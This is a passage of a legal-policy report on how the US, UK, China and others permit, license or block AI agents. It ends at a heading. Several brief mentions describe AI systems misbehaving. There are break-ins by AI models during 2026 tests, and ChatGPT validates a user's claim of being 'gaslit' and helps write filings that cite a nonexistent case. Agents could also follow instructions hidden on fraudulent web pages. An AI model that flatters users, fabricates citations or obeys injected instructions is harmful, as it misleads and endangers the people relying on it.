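Amazon bases its case on property rights. A shopkeeper may refuse entry to a customer's assistant, and Amazon sees no reason why a website's owner should have less control over its servers. In its petition for rehearing, Amazon argues that the ruling weakened owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". There is also a security risk, because an agent inside a customer's account can see addresses and order history and can spend money. The break-ins by AI models during tests in 2026 make such worries hard to dismiss. Amazon adds that other intermediaries accept its position, and that food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

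Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others. EFF later said the ruling was legally and technically correct because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the statutes (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*).

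The argument for users applies beyond shopping. People have always chosen the software they use to browse the web, including ad blockers, password managers and the screen readers that blind people use. If a website owner's objection were enough to make using a program a form of hacking, the owner could use federal criminal law against customers who avoid its advertisements. Perplexity made this point about Amazon's motives when it complained that Amazon "bombards" its users with advertising. Both companies have an interest in the dispute. In Digiday, the analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas suggests that if AI shopping is the future, Amazon wants to build it itself.

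The two sides are closest to agreement on disclosure. In its complaint, Amazon first asks that Perplexity disclose when its agent is using the store. This would hardly inconvenience users, but an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so a duty to disclose would in practice give Amazon the veto it wants. A law could require agents to identify themselves and also limit the grounds on which large websites may refuse them. No American court can impose that compromise under the CFAA, because it can only find a defendant liable or not liable. The statute also carries prison sentences, which is a good reason to reserve it for real break-ins and let website owners rely on milder remedies.

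### Bans without a legislature

A footnote in the ruling confirms that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, and in September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, but Meta declined. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta said at the launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

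A technical block is the website owner's quickest remedy because it doesn't require going to court or proving a loss, but someone has to recognise the agent first. According to Modern Retail (2025), Amazon has used its robots.txt file since November 2025 to exclude one of OpenAI's bots, which fetches live information for ChatGPT users. But developers can ignore the file. Blocking an agent by its fingerprint works until the developer changes the fingerprint, as Perplexity did.

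Contract law is hard to use against users. If the toner firm has an account with the shop, it has probably accepted terms that exclude agents, so sending one would breach them. But the shop would struggle to prove damages, because it sold a cartridge at its usual price. Closing the firm's account would be simpler and would hurt the firm more. Few retailers will want to sue thousands of their own customers, which is why Amazon has pursued developers instead.

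If a developer never accepted the shop's terms, the shop can try a claim for interference with contract, arguing that the developer knowingly led users to break their agreements. Perplexity would find it hard to claim ignorance after Amazon's letter. Amazon could also point to Perplexity's earlier promise to stay away, if it can prove that the promise was binding.

Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone else's movable property, looks less promising. In 2000 a court in California used it to stop a price-comparison service from sending eBay's servers about 100,000 requests a day. In 2003, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, the California Supreme Court required proof that the intruder had damaged the computers or made them work less well. An agent that opens only the few pages its user would have opened does neither, but millions of agents comparing prices all day might.

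On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The charge is serious because much of the ruling rests on what those servers do. Constantin reports that both this complaint and the block on Muse rely on contract law instead of hacking law. LinkedIn used the same approach against hiQ and won.

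Private owners can often ban agents from their websites even where the state does not. The toner firm has only weak permission, so any shop can refuse its agent. A shop does not need evidence of harm to justify its ban, as a Montana city would, and it can lift the ban in return for a commission. One small shop's refusal hardly matters when the agent can go elsewhere. But if the largest retailers all refuse, a shopping agent may be of little use even if it is lawful everywhere. In *Amazon's fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) asks whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents, and how money will change hands.

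A dispute in China shows how quickly a private ban can work. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone whose assistant, Doubao, could read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps. Users soon reported that WeChat, the country's dominant messaging and payment app, logged them out when the assistant tried to operate it. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said its existing security checks were the cause. Within days, ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat and announced limits on its use in financial apps and some games.

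## Fields where the default is reversed: medicine, law, finance and driving

Default permission doesn't apply in medicine, legal services, finance and driving. Even countries that otherwise leave agents alone reserve some work in these fields for those with a licence or other authorisation, so a company that uses an agent for such work without authorisation is usually breaking the law from the start. For example, an office manager doesn't need a licence to have an agent buy toner, and the same agent can fill in a doctor's request form to renew a prescription for blood pressure tablets. But the agent may not approve the prescription, because every American state reserves that decision for licensed professionals.

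### How a licensing rule works

A licensing rule defines an activity, lets a class of people qualify to do it and bars everyone else. The Utah Legislature, for example, defines a licence as a state authorisation, based on "personal qualifications", that a person needs to work lawfully in an occupation for pay. Software has no personal qualifications, so an agent cannot get a licence of this kind however well it performs.

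A licensed professional can still use the agent as a tool and answer for the result. Otherwise, the state has to change its rules. It can suspend a rule temporarily, as Utah has done for prescriptions, or create a new kind of licence for machines, as several legislatures have done for cars.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's AI office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025. Deseret News (2026) reported the approval on 6 January. Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions a doctor has already written for chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It must check for new side effects, allergies and drug interactions, and it may not change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, gives the price as $4 per renewal. It says the chief legal concern is that an AI that makes clinical judgments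 and prescribes is practising medicine.

Oversight loosens in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them. In the third, a doctor reviews only a random sample, about 10% according to Dinsmore. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 renewals in total. The state has since required 250 for each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and has removed two drugs from the list, the sedative butalbital and the heart drug flecainide.

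There is still little evidence that this is safe. Doctronic's proposal relies on a study, co-written by the company's chief executive, of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or telephone. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%, and the study did not measure how well the AI renews prescriptions. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, states that the AI office had heard of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found vulnerabilities. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

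In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. They feared that the AI would eventually authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused the next day, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every decision. This answered the objection only for the first phase. The board's role is advisory, so it could not force a suspension.

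On 5 October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. A new prescription is riskier than a renewal because no doctor has previously chosen the drug for that patient. The state therefore lets the AI treat only adults with mild or moderate acne, and choose only from a short list of creams and gels. It must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

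ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of Nolla's pilot. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. The AI office describes stricter rules for such pilots. Two independent doctors must approve each prescription at first, and a company may advance only if doctors agree with its AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed a case it was supposed to refuse.

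Nolla reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. That would meet the agreement threshold, but agreement is an imperfect measure of safety because the few recommendations clinicians disagree with could include dangerous mistakes.

### Permission with an end date

Utah's scheme is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes particular rules for a company for a limited time and monitors the results. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one in 2016. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) limits the first term to 12 months and allows up to two 12-month extensions. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and Nolla's ends on 5 October 2027. The state can end either agreement at any time and for any reason.

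A company in the sandbox has strong permission, because the state has considered its plans and expressly allowed them. But unlike Montana's right to compute, this permission doesn't protect the company if the state changes its mind. The company also has to show that the potential benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks. The arrangement partly satisfies both sides of the dispute over precaution, since the company has to make a case for safety before it starts, and the state gets the practical evidence that Thierer thinks only experience can supply.

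The permission is also narrow. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed despite the word "draft", commits the state's licensing division not to enforce the rules on unlicensed practice against these renewals. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration. A Utah sandbox could not waive that requirement.

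Every prescription also goes out under the name of a licensed doctor, whom the AI office describes as accountable and bound by the usual licensing standards. However, the Doctronic agreement suspends enforcement of several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. An injured patient could still sue that doctor, but the state has given up much of its power to discipline the doctor for relying on the AI.

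Sandboxes can also give a company time to correct an accidental breach. Under a 2024 agreement, ElizaChat, a mental wellness app for teenagers, has 30 days to fix the problem if its AI has conversations that require a therapist's licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware among the states with their own sandboxes. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal sandbox with waivers of up to ten years.

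### When legal help becomes practising law

American law has not always reserved legal work for lawyers. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise in 1842, and Indiana gave it to every voter in 1851. Today the states bar unlicensed practice, and courts usually treat applying the law to another person's particular situation as legal practice. A stationer may sell a blank contract, for example, but needs a licence to choose the right one for a customer.

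In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a computer program, amounted to the unauthorised practice of law, and barred its sale in the state. The program asked users questions and helped them pick and complete legal documents. Within months the Texas legislature changed the law so that software does not count as practising law if it carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

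A case in Illinois, still pending in October 2026, raises the same question about ChatGPT. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the allegations made by the insurer, Nippon Life. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim, and her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She showed ChatGPT the lawyer's messages and asked whether she was being "gaslit", and it answered that she was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, one of which cited a case that does not exist. Nippon had to respond to these filings and is suing OpenAI, partly for practising law without a licence.

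Dela Torre did not break the licensing law, because people may represent themselves. The question is whether OpenAI practised law by supplying the filings. Kalish thinks that a friend who had given her the same help would clearly have broken the law. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts words. The court in Perplexity's appeal took a similar view of software, holding that the user was the one who acted. If the Illinois court agrees, Dela Torre wrote her own briefs and nobody broke the licensing law.

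But the analogy with Perplexity is imperfect. Liability depends on who entered a computer under the hacking statute, but on who provided a service under a licensing law, and OpenAI's product supplied the legal reasoning as well as the text. Nippon may have made its case harder to win by relying on a statute written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish thinks the obvious fit was a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon did not invoke it.

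If the toner firm wanted its agent to sue a shop, it would face an older rule that companies must generally appear in American courts through a lawyer, except in small claims. The firm therefore could not represent itself with the agent's help.

English law reserves much less legal work for licensed people. Only a licensed or exempt person may conduct litigation, appear in court or do a few other kinds of legal work, but anybody may give ordinary legal advice. An agent that advises a shopkeeper on a lease is therefore lawful by default, while one that runs the shopkeeper's lawsuit as a service needs an authorised firm behind it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority approved such a firm, Garfield, in 2025. Its AI pursues small unpaid debts through the courts, and named solicitors are accountable for the AI's work. The firm has since won in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based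 law firm wins in court* (2026).

### Investing other people's money

In finance, people usually need permission only if they act for others as a business. Section 19 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which Reed and colleagues cite, forbids anyone to carry on listed financial activities without authorisation or an exemption. The list includes managing other people's investments and advising people on particular investments. Anyone who breaches the section can face up to two years in prison, and the customer can usually get back any money paid under the contract.

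Suppose a British firm tells its agent to put £20,000 of spare cash into bonds. The firm is investing its own money, so it needs no authorisation, whether a manager or an agent picks the bonds. A developer that sells the agent to thousands of customers as a way to manage their savings probably does need authorisation. A developer that sells a general-purpose agent and never mentions investing is harder to classify. If one customer asks the agent to pick bonds, the developer could argue, as OpenAI does in Illinois, that the customer merely used a tool.

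Authorisation gives the regulator a firm to hold responsible. The firm must achieve certain outcomes for its customers, and some of its senior staff are also personally responsible for this. Reed and colleagues read early statements by the Financial Conduct Authority as suggesting that a firm could not excuse a failure by pointing to its AI's autonomy. But the authority's Mills Review of 2026 left the matter to later reform of liability law.

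### Self-driving cars: lawful by silence, then licensed

Self-driving cars were allowed by default before they required permission. In 2010 Google disclosed that its self-driving cars had already driven 140,000 miles, mostly in California. Google had not applied for a permit because none existed.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, examined whether such driving was legal in *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014), which had first appeared in 2012. Smith began with the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited and then looked for a prohibition in three places:

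- The Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 requires every vehicle to have a driver who is "at all times" able to control it. Smith thought a human who could intervene would probably satisfy this.
- Federal vehicle safety standards contained no general ban, though one rule on emergency flashers might cause trouble.
- State traffic codes assumed a licensed human driver without expressly requiring a human to do the driving. New York was unusual in requiring a hand on the wheel.

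Smith applied "legal until banned" carefully and concluded only that automated cars were probably legal. It was unclear how a duty to drive prudently applied to a computer. The conclusion was also weaker for an empty car, because Smith's argument that the Geneva Convention allowed automated driving depended on a human who could take over.

Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars in 2011, and California followed in 2012. California now issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one and for offering cars to the public. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the testing permit, which cost $150. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous under the statute because they needed constant human monitoring. The state cancelled the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona,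 whose governor welcomed the company.

Texas took longer to reverse the default. A 2017 law gave companies a strong permission by expressly allowing driverless cars and stopping cities from regulating them. In 2025 the legislature passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation to run such cars commercially. As with Montana's right to compute, the earlier permission did not bind the legislature.

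#### California suspends Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. The department said Cruise had not initially disclosed the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

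Because Cruise needed a permit, the state could take its cars off the road three weeks after the crash without suing anyone or proving negligence. Regulators had not detected the fault before approving the cars, so in this case the power to withdraw permission quickly was more useful than the power to refuse it. Less than two months before the crash, another Californian agency had allowed Cruise to charge for rides at all hours throughout San Francisco, over the city's objections.

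#### Authorisation in Britain

The British government concluded in 2015 that companies could already test self-driving cars on public roads if a test driver was ready to take over. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces this reliance on existing law with a full permission scheme, which ministers planned to bring into force in the second half of 2027. To be authorised, a car must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a human monitoring it, and the government must write its safety principles with the aim that authorised cars drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and an operator needs a separate licence to run journeys with nobody on board in charge of the car.

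The Act also settles who is responsible for what the system does, a question that remains open for agents. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that the person in the driving seat will not be criminally liable for what the car does while it drives itself. Responsibility moves to the company behind the driving system. British law therefore both permits self-driving and assigns responsibility for it. Utah's sandbox assigns responsibility only partly, by putting a doctor's name on each prescription.

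### What the record shows about permits and safety

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The state required no special permit for testing. Federal investigators mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that Arizona's insufficient oversight had contributed. The crash is some evidence for permits, but California's testing permit would also have allowed a car with an inattentive safety driver.

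Waymo, a sister company of Google, has a much better record. Its researchers (Kusano et al., 2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving on similar roads and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in this result, though the difference is large. It drove many of those miles in Arizona, where companies mostly certify their own compliance, so we cannot credit its success to California's permits.

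The record therefore does not show that permits prevent crashes, but permits do give regulators information and a quick way to act on it. California requires companies to report collisions, and federal rules have required this nationwide since 2021. Some of the required data are poor. For years, California had companies count how often a human took over from the computer, but companies could lower this number by testing on easy roads.

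### Why agents are harder to license than cars

A regulator can test a self-driving car because everybody knows what it is supposed to do. Reed and colleagues observe that the rules for such cars are specific to driving and centre on testing before use, while an agent is a general-purpose technology that people adapt to many tasks. The toner agent could also draft a lawsuit or pick bonds. No single test covers both tasks, and general office work has no obvious equivalent of a crash rate per mile.

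Cars are also easy for the police to find and stop, because they have number plates and travel on public roads. Interface points out that people may not know they are dealing with an agent, let alone who runs it. A Californian official can order a taxi off the street, but an agent may run on a server in another country.

A task is easier to license than a general-purpose agent, and Utah licenses tasks. Its permission covers acne creams or renewals from a fixed list, and Nolla's AI has no authority to do anything else. Such limits are easiest to enforce where a person or institution checks for authority before the act takes effect. A pharmacist will not dispense blood pressure tablets on the toner agent's instructions, even if its reasoning is sound. But nobody checks the same agent's authority when it tells the office manager which tablets to stop taking, or whether to sue the shop.

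## China: filing, restricted fields and user authorisation

China comes closer than any other large country to requiring permission for AI in general. Since August 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has vetted generative AI services in every field before their public release. But the vetting mainly concerns what a model writes, so it doesn't cover most of what an agent does. China first addressed agents' actions across all fields in May 2026, in a policy document that sets no penalties. In November it added checks on agents to the licence that every new phone model already needs.

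### Filing a model

The duty to file comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven Chinese central government ministries and agencies issued jointly. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, but it comes from older rules on forums, chat groups and live streaming, where people can spread opinions or organise, and a general-purpose public chatbot clearly fits it.

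In practice, filing takes four steps:

1. The provider tests its own model and writes a report on the results.
2. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office tries out the model and, if satisfied, passes the application to the CAC in Beijing.
4. The CAC reviews the application, gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.

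A developer whose product calls a model that someone else has filed can use a shorter procedure and register the product with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. The regulator also tells providers to display the name and number of the model they use.

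Providers test their own models under a 2024 technical standard, which a national standard has since replaced. The 2024 version lists 31 kinds of risk, including incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. A model that refuses everything would pass that test, so the standard also requires the model to refuse no more than 5% of a set of sensitive but permissible questions.

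None of the 31 kinds covers an agent that overspends or uses a stolen password, so a model could pass every test and still order 500 toner cartridges instead of five.

Article 4 of the Measures bars services from producing content such as calls to overturn the socialist system, threats to national unity, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The regulator's notices list only completed filings. The 1,245 completions show that many companies complete the process, but nobody outside the regulator can use them to calculate a failure rate or count the companies that never applied.

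Foreign services face a higher barrier, since Article 20 lets the CAC have them blocked if they break the rules. App stores enforce similar limits. The lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a leading app store announced on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services. The store told the developers they lacked the necessary licences.

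### Filing or permission?

In Chinese law a filing is formally weaker than a licence. The Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 does not let ministries create licences through their own rules, which is presumably one reason the seven bodies chose the word "filing". The older rules on algorithms cited in Article 17 give providers ten working days after launch to file. In practice, though, the regulator treats filing a model as a condition of launching it.

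In March 2026 Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that Apple had offered on American iPhones since October 2024, briefly went live in China by mistake and Apple withdrew it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live in China Before Regulatory Approval* (2026). On 15 July the CAC published a list of seven AI services for phones that had completed the filing process, from Apple, Samsung and five Chinese manufacturers. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) calls this "regulatory approval" and notes that the CAC had never before cleared models tailored to smartphones. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) describes it as registration. For Apple, registration had the same effect as approval, because the company kept its features off the market until it had a filing number.

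Filing may not explain the whole delay, because Apple also needed a Chinese partner, Alibaba, and still had no product on sale three months after the clearance. In October its executive chairman, Tim Cook, said a test version would appear later that month with translation, writing tools and image clean-up, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). This first batch of features leaves out the AI-powered Siri, the one most likely to act as an agent. So Apple had to go through the filing process for tools that only edit text and pictures.

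How the same process applies to a toner agent depends on who offers it and to whom. A developer that sells the agent to the Chinese public must file the model if it built the model itself, or register the product if it uses a filed model such as Alibaba's Qwen. The developer could argue that an agent that only orders office supplies has no capacity to mobilise anybody, but most agents can also chat and write, which weakens the argument. A firm that builds an agent for its own purchasing department falls under the exemption for internal use. An office manager who only uses an agent does not have to file anything.

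### The OpenClaw craze

OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, spread through China in early 2026, and the filing system hardly applied to it. The software runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions by chat message, and can read files, browse the web and run other programs. Chinese users called running it "raising a lobster", after its mascot.

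In March 2026 Shenzhen's Longgang district and a high-tech zone in Wuxi encouraged the OpenClaw craze by proposing subsidies for companies that built on it. Within days, according to press reports, government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office computers. Some had to report copies that staff had already installed. A vulnerability platform run by the industry ministry advised other users to use the official version, keep it off the open internet and grant it as few permissions as possible. Draft security guidance for deploying such agents followed.

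The subsidies and the warnings conflict less than they seem to, because a bank has far more to lose than a start-up trying out a new tool. An agent that can read every file on a bank employee's computer can also follow instructions hidden on a fraudulent web page.

OpenClaw also revealed a gap in the rules. The software contains no model of its own, so each user connects it to one. If the user chose a Chinese model, its provider had probably filed it, but no Chinese company was responsible for the agent itself, and the filing tests would have missed its main dangers anyway. The authorities therefore relied on advice and on instructions to state-controlled bodies. A private firm could still use OpenClaw to buy supplies such as toner. This was consistent with the principle of default permission for businesses, which Li Keqiang, then China's premier, had endorsed in 2014.

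### The Opinions of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which directs economic planning, issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full English translation. The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". A script that monitors stock and reorders toner arguably perceives, remembers and executes, so only the words "autonomous" and "decision-making" exclude it. This vagueness does less harm than it would in a statute with penalties, because the Opinions mostly set tasks for officials and industry.

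#### Three classes of decision

Item 6 of the Opinions calls for clear boundaries between three classes of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises them
- decisions that the agent may make by itself.

Even in the third class, the user keeps a right to know and the final say. The agent must never exceed what the user has authorised.

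The Opinions do not assign specific decisions to classes, so developers have to guess until regulators or standards bodies fill in the detail. A cautious developer of the toner agent might let the agent choose the shop, put payment in the second class with the manager's spending limit as advance authorisation, and leave a yearly subscription or any release of the customer list to the manager. Another developer might reasonably think that an instruction to restock toner also covers a subscription. Using a dentist's stolen password belongs in no class, because item 6 applies only within the law.

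The order for 500 cartridges clearly exceeds the manager's authorisation, but the Opinions do not settle who pays for it. Under China's 2018 E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system binds the party that uses the system, so the shop would start in about as strong a position as in the United States. It is also unclear what effect a final say has once the agent has paid.

#### Tiers of control

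Item 11 of the Opinions sorts agents by where people use them and how much harm they could do. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the sector's regulator decide which uses to permit. They may also require filing and testing, and may recall products. In lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, companies assess themselves and report information, while platforms and industry bodies supervise them. This is close to Singapore's voluntary framework.

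The toner agent does office work, so it belongs in the lower tier. The same agent might move to the upper tier if a hospital used it to order drugs. The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, though elsewhere they support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. Geopolitechs expects stricter rules for finance, government services and the courts as well.

If regulators carry out item 11 as written, default permission will end in the sensitive fields, because each use will have to be one of those permitted. This resembles Utah's licensing of tasks. The power to recall agents could be just as valuable, since a regulator that had missed a flaw in a medical agent could still order it off the market, as California did with Cruise's taxis.

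### Policy without penalties

The Opinions contain no commencement date or penalty clause. Some commentators say they became enforceable on 15 July 2026, probably confusing them with China's separate rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbot companions, which took effect that day. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the central government carries on its English website, calls the Opinions "guidelines".

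The difference matters because Chinese law ranks its documents. The Interim Measures of 2023 are departmental rules, and regulators can penalise a provider that breaks them. Opinions are policy documents, which rank lower and cannot create fines under the Administrative Penalty Law. If the toner agent's developer ignored the three classes of decision, a regulator could punish it only under another law, such as the one on personal information. Many of the verbs in the Opinions are "explore", "study" and "encourage", which would be hard to enforce even in a binding rule.

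Wang Xinrui, a lawyer quoted in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks the Opinions are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and the large platforms, and give them rules for pilots and testing. These bodies buy a great deal of software, so a developer that wants their business will follow the Opinions even without the threat of a fine.

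The call for self-regulation has already led to a pact. Kuai Keji's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) reports that 20 companies and institutions published it on 4 November, with eight promises on matters such as security, users' rights and making agents work with one another's systems. Tencent and Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese business, both helped draft it despite their dispute over the Doubao phone assistant. The signatories accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, but this is a weak sanction if two of the largest have another dispute.

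### A licence for the phone

Two days after the pact, the industry ministry tightened the rules for agents that come installed on phones, tablets and wearable devices. Chinese telecommunications law already requires a network access licence for phones, so the ministry could attach new conditions without creating a new licence. National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) lists the main conditions. The device must pass a fraud-risk assessment and a check on how its agent and hardware work together. Agents should carry a unique identity code. If the device changes significantly after approval, the manufacturer must tell the ministry and have it tested as required.

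The ministry has also addressed the problem that software can change after it is tested for approval. Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, reports that manufacturers who upgrade an agent over the internet must first draw up a plan, have experts assess it and collect comments. This should catch a bad upgrade before it reaches millions of phones, though it may also slow urgent security fixes.

The phone holds the licence, although the headline of People's Daily Online's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) is about preinstalled agents now needing a licence to work. The checks mainly cover agents that the manufacturer installs. If an office manager's new phone can buy toner by itself, its agent should have passed the check. A toner agent that runs on a server, or that the manager installs on a laptop, has not been through that check.

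The notice also encourages app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. American courts have no comparable tool in disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity. A declaration would warn users in advance, but neither report of the notice mentions any limit on the grounds for refusing. Tencent, for example, could declare WeChat closed to agents.

### Deploy first, govern along the way

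Geopolitechs sums up China's approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way", and there is good evidence for this. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official names leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks, and also repeats a government target that more than 70% of users should adopt agents and similar applications by 2027. The government is therefore promoting agents before they are proven safe. ByteDance and ZTE released their agent phone 11 months before the ministry announced its checks on such phones.

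Businesses have also adopted agents quickly. Zhou, Wang and Li (2026), in *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业*, report that the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. They do not name the survey behind these figures, and they also cite a KPMG survey in which 88% of companies had built agents into their systems but only 24% had earned a return. The true level of use is therefore uncertain, but nothing suggests that a lack of permission is holding companies back. Zhou, Wang and Li say the obstacles are agents' unreliable performance on long tasks and the security risks.

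China does impose strict prior control on models. Apple had to keep translation software off Chinese phones until it had a filing number, while anyone could download OpenClaw and give it access to their files. The state also controls who may own the developers. China Policy notes that just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the authorities blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal.

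So the rules can treat the same toner agent very differently depending on which model it uses. A developer that builds it on a filed Chinese model can register it locally and start selling it without any authority having tested how it spends money. A developer that builds it on an unfiled American model cannot lawfully offer it to the Chinese public, even if the agent spends money carefully. This approach makes sense if the main danger is what a model might tell millions of people, but it protects much less well against an agent that empties one firm's account.

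The division may not last. In its 2026 legislative plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster work on AI law, and Wang expects narrow statutes that each deal with a typical risk. Unlike the ministries, the State Council can create licences by regulation, so it could turn the upper tier of the Opinions into a true licensing scheme. The hospital's drug-ordering agent would then be illegal until approved, while the toner firm's agent could still buy without approval.

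## The European Union and other jurisdictions

The European Union applies two opposite defaults to AI agents. The AI Act lets developers sell most AI systems without a prior check, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits anyone from processing personal data without a legal basis. A firm's AI agent may therefore buy toner cartridges freely, but the firm needs a legal basis for the agent to open a customer's email.

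### What the AI Act bans, checks and leaves alone

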